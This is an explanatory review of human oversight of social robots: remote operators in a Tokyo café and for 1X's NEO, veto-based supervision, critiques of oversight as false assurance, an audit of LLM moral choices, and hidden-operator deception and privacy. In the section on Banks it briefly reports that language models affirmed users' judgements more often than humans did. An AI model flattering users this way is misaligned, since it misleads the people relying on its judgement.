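For some operators, the work itself is the main benefit. Barbareschi, Kawaguchi and colleagues (*I am both here and there*, 2023) studied a Tokyo café that employed 65 disabled people to serve customers through robots called OriHime. The workers, whom the café calls pilots, log in from home for shifts of one to four hours. A small OriHime on each table has a camera, a microphone, a speaker and arms that wave on command. A larger one carries drinks, following lines on the floor to the table the pilot selects.

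Six pilots helped develop a way of running several robots at once. None could take an ordinary in-person job, because of medical problems and inaccessible surroundings. Two used eye movements and adapted clickers to control their computers. Four had done other remote work and disliked how solitary it was. All six said that entertaining customers was one of their favourite parts of the café job.

The idea of operating several robots at once came from the pilots. Each had been limited to one robot, so customers met a different pilot at the door, at the desk and at the table. The pilots wanted to accompany customers through the whole visit, as floor staff in other cafés could, and one experimented with two robots after closing time. The system that followed gave each pilot up to four robots: one at the entrance, one at the desk, one on the table and one to bring the drinks. The pilots wrote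 scripts for each robot but dropped them because they found them too restrictive.

The team tested the system during a one-hour shift with 24 customers at six tables. One pilot used the robot at the desk to tell a group that their table was number six, and waved to them from the robot already on that table. Another chatted at the table while bringing over the drinks. Barbareschi and colleagues conclude that the system gave pilots more control over how they looked after customers. It also took more mental effort, and some customers found it confusing to meet the same person in two robots.

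The café's pilots use the robots to be present more than they oversee them. The robots automate a few gestures and the route to the table, but the pilot does the talking, so the software proposes no sentences for the pilot to veto. The café shows that remote operation can provide work that people want, but it is much weaker evidence for the idea of calling a person only when the software fails.

Those two aims may conflict. Under Kawahara's plan, software would do most of the chatting and the operator would take over conversations that had gone wrong, so the pilots would lose much of the social contact they took the job for. Better software would also mean fewer operators for the same number of customers. A business that uses robots to save on wages has a strong incentive to automate the conversation, though a café that exists to employ disabled people can decide not to.

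### Remote operators for home humanoids

Home humanoids are borderline social robots, because their makers sell them mainly for housework. NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid made by 1X, also holds conversations using a built-in language model. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced it in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month.

On its product page, 1X says that NEO works autonomously by default. For a chore it does not know, the owner can schedule a "1X Expert", who guides the robot remotely and helps it learn the task. The page describes this as supervising NEO's actions, but it is remote control. According to Fortune (2025), a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset accesses the robot's body and cameras. Fortune also reports that NEO did none of the tasks autonomously in a test with a *Wall Street Journal* reporter. In July 2026, *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) relayed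 a *WIRED* report that engineers had preprogrammed or remotely controlled some of the movements in a video of NEO's new hands.

The company promises owners several controls. Owners can set when an operator may take over, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*. The Robot Report adds that they can mark parts of the home as off limits and have the robot blur people's faces. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), a Russian magazine article, says that the operator connects only with the owner's permission and that a light ring on the robot's head shows when a session is live.

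With NEO, the owner decides beforehand which chores need a person, so software does not have to detect a failure in time. But a scheduled Expert cannot help if NEO later makes a mistake on its own. 1X also describes Experts only as helping with chores, not as stepping in when a conversation goes wrong. An unsuitable reply from the language model could matter more to a lonely owner than a badly done chore.

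BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that 1X sees remote operation as a short-term step towards full autonomy. Bernt Børnich, the company's chief executive, has said that 1X cannot improve the product without its customers' data. Part of the operator's job is therefore to train NEO to work without help, and the owner pays for a robot that is still learning.

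Very little evidence from customers' homes existed in late 2026. 1X had started production in California and planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. The company said in *NEO Factory* that it was still expanding tests in its own employees' homes. Tesla was further behind, having delayed customer deliveries of its humanoid to late 2027, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*.

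The service could need many operators. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* puts the factory's first-year capacity at 10,000 robots. If 10,000 owners each booked one hour of help a week, 1X would need about 250 operators working 40 hours a week.

### Robots that alert care staff

A care service can require much less human involvement. Hyodol, a talking companion doll for older people in South Korea, can alert care staff if it detects no movement for a long time. The staff then phone or visit the person rather than take control of the doll.

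Having remote operators step in only when needed could let a small team look after many people, but how much staff time this saves depends heavily on the number of false alarms. If each of 200 dolls raised one false alarm a month, staff would make six or seven unnecessary calls or visits a day. Staff also can't tell from a movement alert what the doll has been saying.

### When the operator has lost the thread

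The main objection to calling an operator only when needed is that the operator joins partway through the conversation and may have missed what came before. This hardly mattered at the station, because the operator could have the robot ask again where the visitor wanted to go. But suppose a woman has spent six minutes telling a robot about her husband's death and then goes quiet. An operator who joins at that point and cheerfully asks about her family could do more harm than the silence.

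Kawahara and colleagues reply that the system can show the operator what has happened. Their prototype gives ten seconds' notice before a switch and displays the reason, so the operator knows whether the user has gone quiet or the software has been giving bad replies. It also shows a transcript with the names of people and places highlighted. They want future versions to add a short summary.

Ten seconds is enough to read a few lines, but the operator may be busy. In an example from the pilot, the operator was helping a user who had fallen silent. The program then detected inappropriate replies in another conversation, moved the operator there, and returned the first user to the software. An operator in that position has to read about the second person while still talking to the first.

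The transcript can also be wrong, because it comes from speech recognition. If a recognition error caused a bad reply, the operator may read the same error. The station robot misrecognised almost four in five of the utterances it picked up, and a transcript of that quality would have been useless. Modern software should do far better, but the conversations it refers to an operator are likely to include those it transcribed least accurately.

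The robot can keep talking to give the operator a little more time. Shiomi and colleagues suggest fillers such as the Japanese "etto", roughly "well...", and Kawahara and colleagues suggest having the software chat until the operator is free. The student pilot compared having an operator with having none, so it did not test whether the notice and the transcript helped. Experiments on takeover prompts address that question more directly.

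Operators who are there from the start mostly avoid this problem. A café pilot has usually been with the customers since they arrived, and an Expert who logs in to do the laundry has no earlier conversation to catch up on. Both arrangements take far more of an operator's time than joining only when something goes wrong.

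## The case that human oversight gives false assurance

A veto or an on-call operator protects people only if the overseer catches the robot's mistakes. Some critics of automated decision-making doubt that people can do this, and think that requiring human oversight can itself do harm.

The argument that human oversight gives false assurance comes from Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which examines 41 policies on software that helps governments make decisions.

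1. People cannot reliably do the checking that these policies ask of them.
2. Requiring oversight nevertheless makes a risky system look acceptable, so agencies adopt it without fixing its underlying faults.
3. The harm from systems adopted in this way can exceed the harm that the people overseeing them prevent.
4. Requiring oversight can therefore leave the public worse protected than having no requirement.

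Green argues mainly for the first two claims and adds that oversight lets vendors and agencies shift blame onto the person doing the checking. The conclusion also depends on the third claim, which is harder to establish because it requires knowing what an agency would have done without the oversight requirement.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how Michigan's unemployment agency used software that accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Of the accusations that a person had reviewed, 44% were wrong. Human review apparently helped a great deal, although the two groups of cases may have differed. But few people who heard that a human had reviewed the accusations would expect so many to be wrong.

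Green's argument is about government decisions, so applying it to robots requires care. Goldenfein (2026), in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, agrees that studies consistently find that human oversight does not improve performance. But he objects that researchers generalise from highly stylised experiments and treat oversight as the same thing regardless of who does it and where they work.

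### Whether people can do the checking

A caseworker reviewing a fraud accusation has to judge events she did not see, and may never learn whether she was right. A therapist beside a robot sees within seconds how the child reacts, and usually knows the child. But the caseworker has more time to decide, since she can put the file aside until tomorrow.

The teacher in the SPARC trial rejected or replaced most of the robot's proposals in the published minute, so she was not approving them automatically. If anything, she cancelled too many. Cancelling every proposal would protect a child from bad sentences, but it requires no judgement and leaves the robot silent and of little use. The claim that people cannot check a robot's proposals seems too strong for a therapist who is in the room with a simple robot that uses prewritten phrases.

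The case looks much more plausible for remote operators. When the train station robot misheard one destination as another, it confidently gave the wrong directions and never called the operator. The operator could have been fully alert and still not known about the mistake, and better operator training would not have helped the passenger. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues more generally that many failures of these arrangements are outside the human's control.

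### Whether a supervisor makes a risky robot look acceptable

Few respondents in the DREAM survey accepted robots that replace therapists, which suggests that supervision makes robots more acceptable. In a study that Crootof and colleagues cite, Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman found that people regarded legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But the source of the data mattered far more to them than who or what made the decision, so a human presence may be a fairly weak source of reassurance in some settings.

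Remote operators can also make it possible to sell an unfinished product, as 1X's do for NEO. But none of these examples shows that the reassurance is false. Parents who accept a robot because a therapist is watching are sensible if the therapist can stop it in time. The examples also don't show an organisation choosing a riskier robot because it expected a supervisor to make up for the faults, which they would have to do to support Green's argument.

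### When oversight leaves people worse protected

A little arithmetic shows how much the checking has to achieve. Suppose a robot runs *N* sessions a month, attempts *p* harmful actions per session on average, and has a supervisor who stops a share *c* of them. The number of harmful actions that reach people is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose a clinic without supervisors would use only a scripted robot that makes one harmful remark per 100 sessions. At 100 sessions a month, patients would hear one harmful remark a month. With a therapist supervising, the clinic feels safe enough to run 300 sessions a month with a robot that composes its own sentences. If no one intervened, this robot would make two harmful remarks per 100 sessions, or six a month. The therapist would have to stop more than five of the six for patients to hear fewer harmful remarks than they would from the scripted robot.

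Even a tired therapist who stops one harmful remark in six is an improvement if the clinic would otherwise have run the same robot for the same number of sessions unsupervised. Green's conclusion therefore applies only when oversight changes what an organisation is willing to deploy or replaces a better protection. The calculation also ignores any benefit from the extra 200 sessions and treats all harmful remarks as equally bad.

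### Different jobs for the person in the loop

The discussion so far has treated the supervisor's job as preventing harm. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons lawmakers might want a human in the loop, and several have little to do with catching errors. For a social robot, these reasons might look like this.

| Job | With a social robot | What the supervisor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Stopping an unsuitable sentence | Time to judge and a working veto |
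| Resilience | Taking over when the robot fails | Direct control and practice in using it |
| Justification | Explaining to parents why the robot refused a request | Insight into the software's reasons |
| Dignity | Giving a patient a person to deal with | Contact with the patient |
| Accountability | Answering for what happened | Real authority, if the blame is to be fair |
| Stand-in | Showing that someone has done something about the risk | Only to be there |
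| Friction | Slowing the robot down | A required approval |
| "Warm body" | Keeping a human worker employed | A job |
| Interface | Putting a patient's wishes into terms the robot can use | Knowledge of both |

A form of human oversight that suits one purpose can be useless for another. As Crootof and colleagues note, a person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while a person who explains decisions needs to understand the machine but doesn't need the power to overrule it. An operator who silently replaces a robot's bad sentences may correct errors well, but does nothing for the dignity of a patient who believes that no human is involved. Requiring an operator to approve each reply adds friction by slowing the robot down, but a child waiting for an answer experiences the delay as being ignored.

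Correcting a robot can mean fixing a factual mistake, adapting a generally sensible response to one person, or countering a bias in the software. A therapist is well placed to adapt the robot to the boy in front of her, but she would struggle to notice that it is slightly less patient with girls, because that would show up only across many sessions, most of which she did not attend.

The Tokyo café with remote-controlled robots succeeds at employing disabled people whether or not its pilots ever correct a machine. Crootof and colleagues do not object to such aims but want them stated openly, because people often defend jobs by claiming that the worker is needed to catch errors. 1X's operators also help train the robot, a role missing from Crootof and colleagues' list, which they say is not complete.

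The stand-in is the clearest case of false assurance, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently serve as stand-ins. If a brochure says that a professional supervises every session, parents will probably assume that the professional can stop the robot from saying something bad, but he or she may only be able to end the session or read the log that evening.

### The people around the supervisor

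Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that oversight is unreliable but thinks research and regulation focus too narrowly on one person and one machine. She draws on the organisation scholars Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law develops through dealings with other people. On this view, how well a therapist supervises a robot from a tablet depends on her relations with colleagues, with the robot's developers and with the people affected.

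Banks worries that AI will weaken the first of these relations, because professionals who get a confident answer from software have less reason to ask a colleague. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that did so. That finding applies more directly to a therapist who asks a chatbot about a case than to one who vetoes a robot's sentences. But a therapist who supervises alone all day could go months without hearing that a colleague would have vetoed something she let through.

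Working with developers can remove errors before anyone has to catch them, as when Mobirobot's team chose non-judgemental phrases. Patients can also help by telling a therapist afterwards that a remark hurt.

Banks's essay does not test the theory, but it makes it seem less likely that people are inherently unable to check a robot's output, since an organisation can make its supervisors better or worse at the job. Even with good relations with colleagues, however, an operator will still have only a few seconds to judge a sentence.

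### Limits, refusals and tests

Critics of oversight would add more protections before a robot is used with people. Green proposes banning some uses altogether. Before using software for anything else, an agency would have to justify it, test how people and the software perform together, and win public approval. A private clinic has no electorate to consult, so the nearest equivalent might be approval from an ethics board that includes patients or parents.

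The simplest measure is to restrict what the robot can say. TIAGo, the stroke-rehabilitation robot, uses prepared sentences, so it can't invent an insult that a person would then have to catch. A hospital could go further and refuse some uses altogether, for example by deciding that no robot should chat freely with a suicidal teenager, however many people supervise the conversation.

Testers can then look for faults in whatever the organisation still wants to use. Crootof and colleagues also recommend risk assessments, performance targets and audits as alternatives or additions to a human in the loop.

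### An audit of whom robots would help first

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) examines whether language models' priorities vary between countries as people's do. It presents GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite with choices like whether a rehabilitation robot should give its last session to a chief executive or a homeless patient when both need it.

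Ng and Kasneci used nine scenarios from care, education and public services. In each, the model had to choose between a larger and a smaller group, a younger and an older person, or a higher-status and a lower-status person. They set every scenario in the United States, China, Japan and Mexico, in the local language, and worded the instructions in four ways. They ran each version 100 times, for a total of 57,600 decisions.

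The comparison data came from the Moral Machine Experiment, in which about 2.3 million people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. People in all four countries preferred to spare the larger group, the young and those of higher status, but to different degrees. On a scale where 0 is the weakest preference among 117 countries and 1 is the strongest, the preference for sparing more people was 0.68 in the United States and 0.00 in Japan. A model matched the human data for this pair of countries if it chose to spare the larger group more often in the American version than in the Japanese one.

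The main score, Kendall's τ, counts such pairs:

τ = (matching pairs − reversed pairs) / all pairs, including ties.

A score of 1 means the model always ranked the countries in the same order as the human data, −1 means it always ranked them in the opposite order, and 0 means matches and reversals cancelled out.

| Model | τ | Versions with the same answer all 100 times | Versions showing no net response to country |
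|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 63.9% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.051 | 60.4% | 31.9% |
| Mistral Large | 0.315 | 32.6% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.069 | 52.8% | 18.1% |
| All four | 0.086 | 52.4% | 28.3% |

The models both ranked a country correctly and leaned the same way as its people in about 31% of the English versions and 32% of the Spanish ones, but only 19% of the Chinese and 17% of the Japanese. Naming the country in the instructions did not improve the overall score, and adding a request to reason step by step lowered it to −0.079. Including examples of local attitudes raised it to 0.319. Some improvement was to be expected, because Ng and Kasneci had matched those examples to the survey data, but it was uneven, and the choices between larger and smaller groups got worse. They consider such long instructions impractical for a robot in conversation.

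For a clinic, the differences between models matter more than the average. In the American scenarios about status, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person 3% of the time and Gemini 90%. Two otherwise identical robots could help different patients first, depending on which model the manufacturer had bought. A therapist who sees one choice at a time might find each one defensible and never notice the pattern. This difference between models is the best evidence here that testing can catch a pattern that a veto would miss.

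The audit has large gaps, though. It used written scenarios rather than a live robot, and only one scenario for each combination of setting and dilemma. The larger group, younger person or higher-status person was always option A. Ng and Kasneci did not swap the order, although they checked that a modest bias towards the first option would not change their main results. Preferences about fatal car crashes may not carry over to decisions about who gets a tutor. All four models had successors by the time the paper appeared, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the audit for its own model.

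A choice is not right just because it matches public opinion. Ng and Kasneci say that the survey describes opinion and that a robot should not necessarily follow the majority. They want audits to help people decide where to impose universal rules, where to adapt to local values and where to require human oversight. But they tested only the software, while Green's proposal would also test the person who is supposed to correct it.

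### What limits and tests miss

Defenders of supervision reply that nobody can list in advance everything that might happen between a robot and a person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes this point about AI agents, programs that carry out many steps by themselves. Developers build agents to be flexible, so they cannot test every sequence of actions, and thorough testing costs more than most organisations can afford. Someone therefore has to judge the agent's actions while it runs.

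Restricting a robot to approved sentences does not remove the problem, because an approved sentence can still be wrong for the moment. "No, that's not right, try again" could pass a script review and still be the wrong thing to say to a boy upset by a slammed door. SPARC's teacher had to correct the timing of prewritten phrases. Tight limits also exclude people, as Kaspar's fixed game did.

But Mitchell and colleagues also supply some of the critics' best arguments. They argue that long use of automation wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires, and they describe users who approve one request after another until they stop reading them. Much of their evidence comes from programmers and other users of AI software. A therapist who still treats children without a robot probably keeps more of her skill, while a remote operator who handles only failures may never acquire it.

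The dispute is mainly about Green's first premise, that people cannot reliably do the checking. Defenders think a supervisor should make a robot more acceptable, so they can agree that it does. Critics can agree that limits and tests miss some errors, but this supports the defenders only if a supervisor catches those errors, which are likely to be ones that nobody trained the supervisor to expect. Before involving any patient, a clinic could measure how well a therapist catches errors by having an actor play the patient, making the robot propose some bad sentences on purpose, and counting how many the therapist stops.

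## The case against operators whom the user cannot see

Suppose the therapist in such a test stops every bad sentence, but does so from another room without the patient's knowledge. Some critics would say she has still wronged him. He believes he is alone with a machine, he may tell it things he would not tell a stranger, and he cannot consent to a listener he does not know about.

Better supervision does not answer this objection. If a woman is telling a robot about her husband's death and a skilled operator takes over unnoticed, the conversation will probably go better and she will probably say more. But she will also have confided in someone she never chose to talk to, and she might well feel spied on if she found out.

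An operator who supplies the robot's words misleads the user about who is talking. A supervisor who only vetoes sentences does not, because the software still writes them, but the supervisor hears as much as the operator would. With such a supervisor, a notice saying that the robot composes its own replies would be true, but the user still would not know that anyone was listening.

### Hidden operators in research

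Researchers have used hidden operators for decades in Wizard of Oz experiments. *Wizard of Oz Studies in HRI* (Riek, 2012) reviewed 54 of these experiments with robots, published between 2001 and 2011. In 72% of them, the operator handled speech and language. While 91% of experimenters limited what the operator could make the robot say or do, only 11% limited what the operator could recognise. In most of these studies, the operator could probably understand everything a participant said, even where an autonomous robot would have caught only part of it.

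Only about three of the 54 studies reported training the operator beforehand, and two reported measuring the operator's mistakes. Riek was mainly concerned with the quality of the experiments, and she proposed new reporting guidelines. But the figures suggest that researchers paid little attention to the person operating the robot.

Researchers hide the operator because they expect participants to behave differently if they know about her. Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues (2022) say in *Questioning Wizard of Oz* that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested this assumption directly. The assumption also raises a problem with consent. If people would behave differently, they would probably want to know about the operator, and if they wouldn't, there is no need to hide her. An ethics board may accept the deception for a half-hour experiment if participants are told at the end. A care home that runs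 the robot every week has no experiment to protect and may never tell people.

The problem is more serious when the user is a child. In *Deception, Secrets, Children, and Robots*, Kory Westlund and Breazeal (2015) describe two incidents from studies in their field, one in which children told secrets to robots and one involving deception about the robot's agency. They ask what this means for children's privacy and trust, and note that many of the same questions will remain when robots run by themselves. With a hidden operator, an adult hears the secret immediately. If the child reveals that someone is hurting them, the adult can't decently keep quiet, and the child may then learn that what they told the robot was never private.

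### Whether people say more to a machine

The objection assumes that people are more open when they think no human is involved. The best test used an on-screen character, not a robot, to conduct health interviews. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) separately varied whether a human or software controlled the character and which of the two participants believed was in control. Participants who believed it was a computer reported less reluctance to disclose and less effort to make a good impression. Who was actually in control affected only their usability ratings. A hidden operator would therefore hear what people say when they believe they are talking to a machine.

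HealthExec's *Patients share more with virtual docs* describes a similar study from the same institute, with 239 participants. Half were told that the conversation was automated and that nobody was observing it. The others were told that a person in another room was manipulating the character. The first group was more willing to disclose private health information. The study didn't test control and observation separately, so a therapist who watches but rarely intervenes can't tell from it whether watching alone would make patients disclose less.

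People also disclose to machines that give them almost no encouragement. In *Personally speaking*, Ferland, Qu and Koutstaal (2026) asked 33 adults to go through their daily schedules with "Joanna", a voice assistant that a researcher secretly operated from another room. Joanna asked about times, places and stress, and never said anything about itself. Across up to four sessions, 28 participants volunteered personal information, and the researchers marked 256 possible disclosures. The 11 participants who never suspected that a human was involved averaged 9.5, while the other 22 averaged about 7. That gap may mean nothing, since a few very talkative people raised the average and about half of the 11 made four or fewer.

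Ferland and colleagues revealed the deception after the last session and let participants change or withdraw their consent. That gives people control over their transcripts, but the researcher operating the robot has already heard what they said.

Some evidence from robots points the other way. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* cites an earlier study in which people shared more with a human than with a humanoid robot, and another in which talking to a robot caused less tension. It also describes an online experiment in which people disclosed more to a robot over ten conversations in five weeks. People may disclose more to a warm, visibly present person than to any robot. But the interview studies are more relevant to deciding whether to conceal an operator, because that decision requires comparing the same robot with and without an announcement. Those studies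 support the objection fairly well for health questions, though researchers have yet to repeat the test with a robot in a clinic.

### Telling people, and whether they believe it

An obvious remedy is to tell people that a human is controlling the robot. Nasir and colleagues tried this with 29 adults who each teamed up with a small robot, QTrobot, to play Connect 4 against a computer. A hidden operator controlled the robot throughout. Before the game, the robot told some players that a human was controlling it, told others that it was fully autonomous, and told the rest nothing about who controlled it. After about half an hour, the players rated how autonomous they thought the robot was.

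| What the robot told the player | Thought it was autonomous | Thought a human controlled it | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human controls it (11 players) | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It is autonomous (9 players) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Nothing (9 players) | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Of the 20 players who got an announcement, true or false, seven believed it, seven believed the opposite and six were unsure. Telling people the truth once, through the robot's own loudspeaker, did not inform most of them. A staff member who pointed to the operator and showed players the controls might have done better.

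The announcement changed behaviour in one way that fits the interview studies. When the robot asked players after the game to prove that they were human, they put more effort into answering if it had claimed to be autonomous. Nasir and colleagues found no significant difference in how much players liked or trusted the robot. Groups of nine to eleven are too small to rule out a difference, but researchers have little reason from this result to assume that an honest announcement would ruin an experiment.

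A larger study with children, *The wizard and I* (2022), had more reassuring results about openness. In it, 168 children aged seven to ten each met a NAO robot once, with an operator working either openly or covertly. The children who knew about the operator saw the robot as less autonomous and less human-like, but they felt just as close to it and trusted it as much. Other kinds of honesty can reduce trust. When Van Straten and colleagues explained to children aged eight and nine that a NAO lacked human capacities such as emotions and self-consciousness, those children trusted it less than a control group did, though they felt no less close to it. If their trust depended partly on a mistaken belief, losing some of it is hardly a reason to leave that belief uncorrected.

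People in *Anthropomorphism of Robots* who were told that a person was controlling a robot rated it as more human-like than an autonomous one, so knowing about an operator does not always make a robot seem more like a machine. One possible explanation in the study is that they were describing the operator rather than the robot.

### A supervisor in plain view

Simply putting the supervisor in the room may not be enough to make users aware that a person is operating the robot. *Therapeutic educational robot enhancing social interactions in the management of obesity* (Prosperi, Guidi and colleagues, 2022) describes a therapy programme in Rome that used a Pepper robot named TERESA in group sessions with 16 patients. An assistant physician sat in the room with a laptop and made no attempt to hide that it was connected to the robot. When the time seemed right, she pressed a button to make TERESA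 give a summary, tell a story about "her friends" or run a quiz. Patients still tended to take TERESA for an intelligent, autonomous assistant.

They were partly right, because the robot carried out each prepared exchange by itself once the physician had started it. They seem to have missed that a person chose when it spoke. Prosperi and colleagues give this as a general impression and do not say how many patients were mistaken, so the programme serves only as an illustration. A student thesis, *The Illusion of an autonomous social robot in a therapy setting*, found something similar with 12 children aged six to nine, who described a robot in equally human terms whether or not they could see the operator.

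The mistake probably did TERESA's patients little harm, since the physician was in the room and they knew she could hear them. But it may have affected how they felt about the robot. According to Prosperi and colleagues, patients did not feel that TERESA was judging them, and accepted corrections from it that they would have taken differently from a therapist. The team also had the robot say some things that were deliberately wrong so that the lead physician could discuss them. The staff had written every correction and every deliberate error. A short explanation at the first session could have made that clear, though patients might then have lost some of the ease that made the robot useful.

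### When the patient does not want a watcher

Therapists watch through a window in the door while young psychiatric patients use Mobirobot, because the children disliked being filmed. Dyck and colleagues call the window a compromise that keeps both supervision and the children's "sense of privacy". The camera also let software recognise a child's movements and adapt the robot's encouragement to them, but the team now uses it only if the patient approves.

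Safety and privacy conflict here, because an unwell child exercising alone needs someone watching who can step in. The window is more private than the camera because it records nothing and lets through little of what the child says. Children who refuse the camera get a less responsive robot.

But a child can have a sense of privacy while somebody is watching. If the child doesn't know that the therapist is at the window, this is a milder form of the problem with a hidden operator. The therapist could fix it by saying, "I'll look in now and then." For most children, keeping quiet about it seems hard to justify. But telling a very anxious child might spoil the session, and the therapist would then have to decide whether the exercise is worth a small deception.

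### Remote viewing in the home

How much a remote operator learns about someone depends heavily on the equipment. In *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, Miniota and Torubarova (2026) compared three ways of operating a conversational robot. The most restricted gave the operator a fixed video view and a written transcript, and the second added live sound. The third put the operator in a virtual-reality headset with stereo video and sound, and passed the operator's own speech, gaze and facial expressions to the robot. Users preferred talking to the robot through the headset system, which also gave the operator the most information about them. A company that wants people to enjoy talking to its robot therefore has a reason to collect more information about them than it strictly needs.

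NEO's remote operators also wear headsets. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s explanation that video of the chores they do becomes training data for the robot. An owner who lets an operator in for an hour to fold laundry may therefore be agreeing to let the footage be kept long after the visit. Owners should be asked for that permission separately, because folding the laundry does not require keeping the footage.

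The privacy controls 1X has promised would help, but each leaves a lot exposed. Blurring a face does not disguise a voice, and an operator can still see a medicine bottle, a letter on the table or a person getting undressed. A no-go zone keeps the robot out of the bedroom, but people also argue, cry and take phone calls in the kitchen. The operator has to see enough to do the job, so software could never blur everything private.

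These controls also belong to the owner, but a visiting grandchild, a cleaner or a lodger in the home has not agreed to anything. According to 1X's own page, as quoted by Token Runner, owners can also pilot NEO "from anywhere in the world" with a phone app and a headset. The unseen operator could then be an owner checking on his mother or his wife, and requiring the owner's permission would not protect her.

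Most people seem to dislike secret filming by a household robot. Cyprus Mail's *If robots could lie would we be okay with it* (2024) describes a survey in which respondents read about a housekeeping robot that secretly recorded video in a rental home. Only 23.6% defended the recording, for instance as a way of keeping visitors safe. The scenario had no live operator, so the figure is better evidence about hidden cameras than about remote help, and people may accept either more readily from a robot they chose to buy.

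Buyers may also start out with the wrong idea of who controls the robot. On 28 October 2026, Token Runner checked nine of a set of ten promotional videos from six humanoid makers, leaving out one from 1X. Three, all from Figure, were labelled as showing an autonomous robot, one was partly labelled, and five had no label either way. Someone who has watched a dozen unlabelled videos could easily assume that a robot in the living room works without a human operator.

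### The people at the controls

Concealment can also be hard on operators. Someone who thinks he is alone with a machine may insult it or behave in ways he never would in front of another person, and a hidden operator can't object without revealing that she is there. The pilots in the Tokyo café work openly, so customers know that a person will hear what they say.

Some researchers who secretly ran robots in awkward or confrontational experiments have reported that it upset them, and ethics reviews generally consider the risk to participants, not to the operator. These experiments were short, and the researchers had designed them. An operator who logs in to strangers' homes for a living has less control over what happens, and might find someone injured on the floor or walk the robot into a violent argument. In Miniota and Torubarova's study, operators found the headset system the most demanding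 of the three but felt the strongest social connection with users through it. That connection could make a distressing conversation worse for the operator.

Operating a robot also takes practice. Mott (2024), in *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts*, interviewed people who already use remotely operated robots in work with children and tested the software with newcomers, who found it confusing and slow to learn. Mott also reports privacy concerns for therapists as well as their clients. A company that hires remote operators should probably give them the same support as other workers exposed to upsetting material, including training, someone to report to, and the right to end a session. It would also have to tell both operators and customers what operators should do when they witness abuse.

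### What openness leaves unsolved

Defenders of remote operation can reply that the problem is hiding the operator, which is avoidable. Manavi, Carros and colleagues, who have operated Pepper robots in care homes since 2017, argue in *Wizard of Oz* (2025) that researchers should tell residents and staff which parts of a conversation a person controls, what is recorded and who has access to it, and whether the operator sees live video, a transcript or nothing. They prefer to sit in the same room as the robot, and their control software does not connect to its camera or microphone. An operator working this way learns only what anyone in the room could see and hear, and so poses little threat to privacy.

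Even these researchers have made exceptions. Pepper often failed to hear small girls, which frustrated them, so the researchers sometimes took over on the spot to keep the conversation going. They meant to be kind, and being ignored by a robot in front of other children can hurt. But telling the girls "I'll help the robot hear you" would have spared them just as well without misleading them.

This reply largely succeeds for competent adults. There is little deception left if they know who can see and hear them, can refuse without losing the service, and get a signal whenever a session is live. The light ring on NEO's head could serve as that signal if everyone in the room knows what it means. People may be less candid once they know a human could be present, and a clinic that regrets this has to accept that its patients had been candid because they wrongly believed they were talking only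 to a machine.

Young children may go on treating a robot as they did before, even after learning that a person controls it. In MIT Media Lab's *Making new (robot) friends*, Jacqueline Kory Westlund recalls speaking through a robot called Mox from a kitchenette in a Boston preschool. Afterwards the researchers showed the 17 children the controls and let them try out the robot's facial expressions. One boy then asked to teach the robot to make a paper aeroplane. When Kory Westlund asked whether he wanted to teach her, he said no, he wanted to teach the robot. *Transparency, teleoperation, and children's understanding of social robots*, her 2016 paper with Breazeal, proposed an experiment to test whether it matters if young children learn about the operator before or after they play.

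The boy may have understood, as a child who talks to a puppet usually knows that someone is moving it. But he most needs to know that a particular adult can hear what he tells the robot and might repeat it. Children keep track of such things to some extent. *The Robot Who Knew Too Much* found that they noticed when a robot revealed private information about them that it should not have had, though whether they minded varied with age and gender. A teacher could check a child's understanding by asking who will know if he tells the robot a secret. If he answers "nobody", the teacher should not leave him to confide in it.

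A woman with dementia might agree to a remote operator at ten o'clock and forget by half past, and a glowing ring won't remind her if she can't remember what it is for. Her daughter can consent on her behalf, but the woman may still not know that someone is listening. None of the experiments on announcing an operator tested people with dementia, so a care home has to rely on judgement. It is safer to choose an arrangement that does not depend on her memory, such as a carer sitting in view beside the robot, or a remote operator who receives an alert but no sound or picture until someone in the room has asked her again.

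## Whether supervision improves results for the person served

People who are told that a robot has a supervisor can decide whether to accept one, but they still won't know whether the supervisor will benefit them. Researchers can test this directly by randomly assigning people to use the same robot with or without a supervisor, then comparing outcomes such as how much pupils learn or how often patients go home upset.

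Researchers have rarely tested whether supervision improves results for the person served. The train station trial came close, finding that the same robot gave correct directions more than twice as often when it had an operator on call. That benefit is large and easy to measure, since directions are either right or wrong. But the people who argue hardest for supervision are usually thinking of a child in therapy or a pupil in a classroom, and there is much less evidence for those settings.

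### The SPARC classroom experiment

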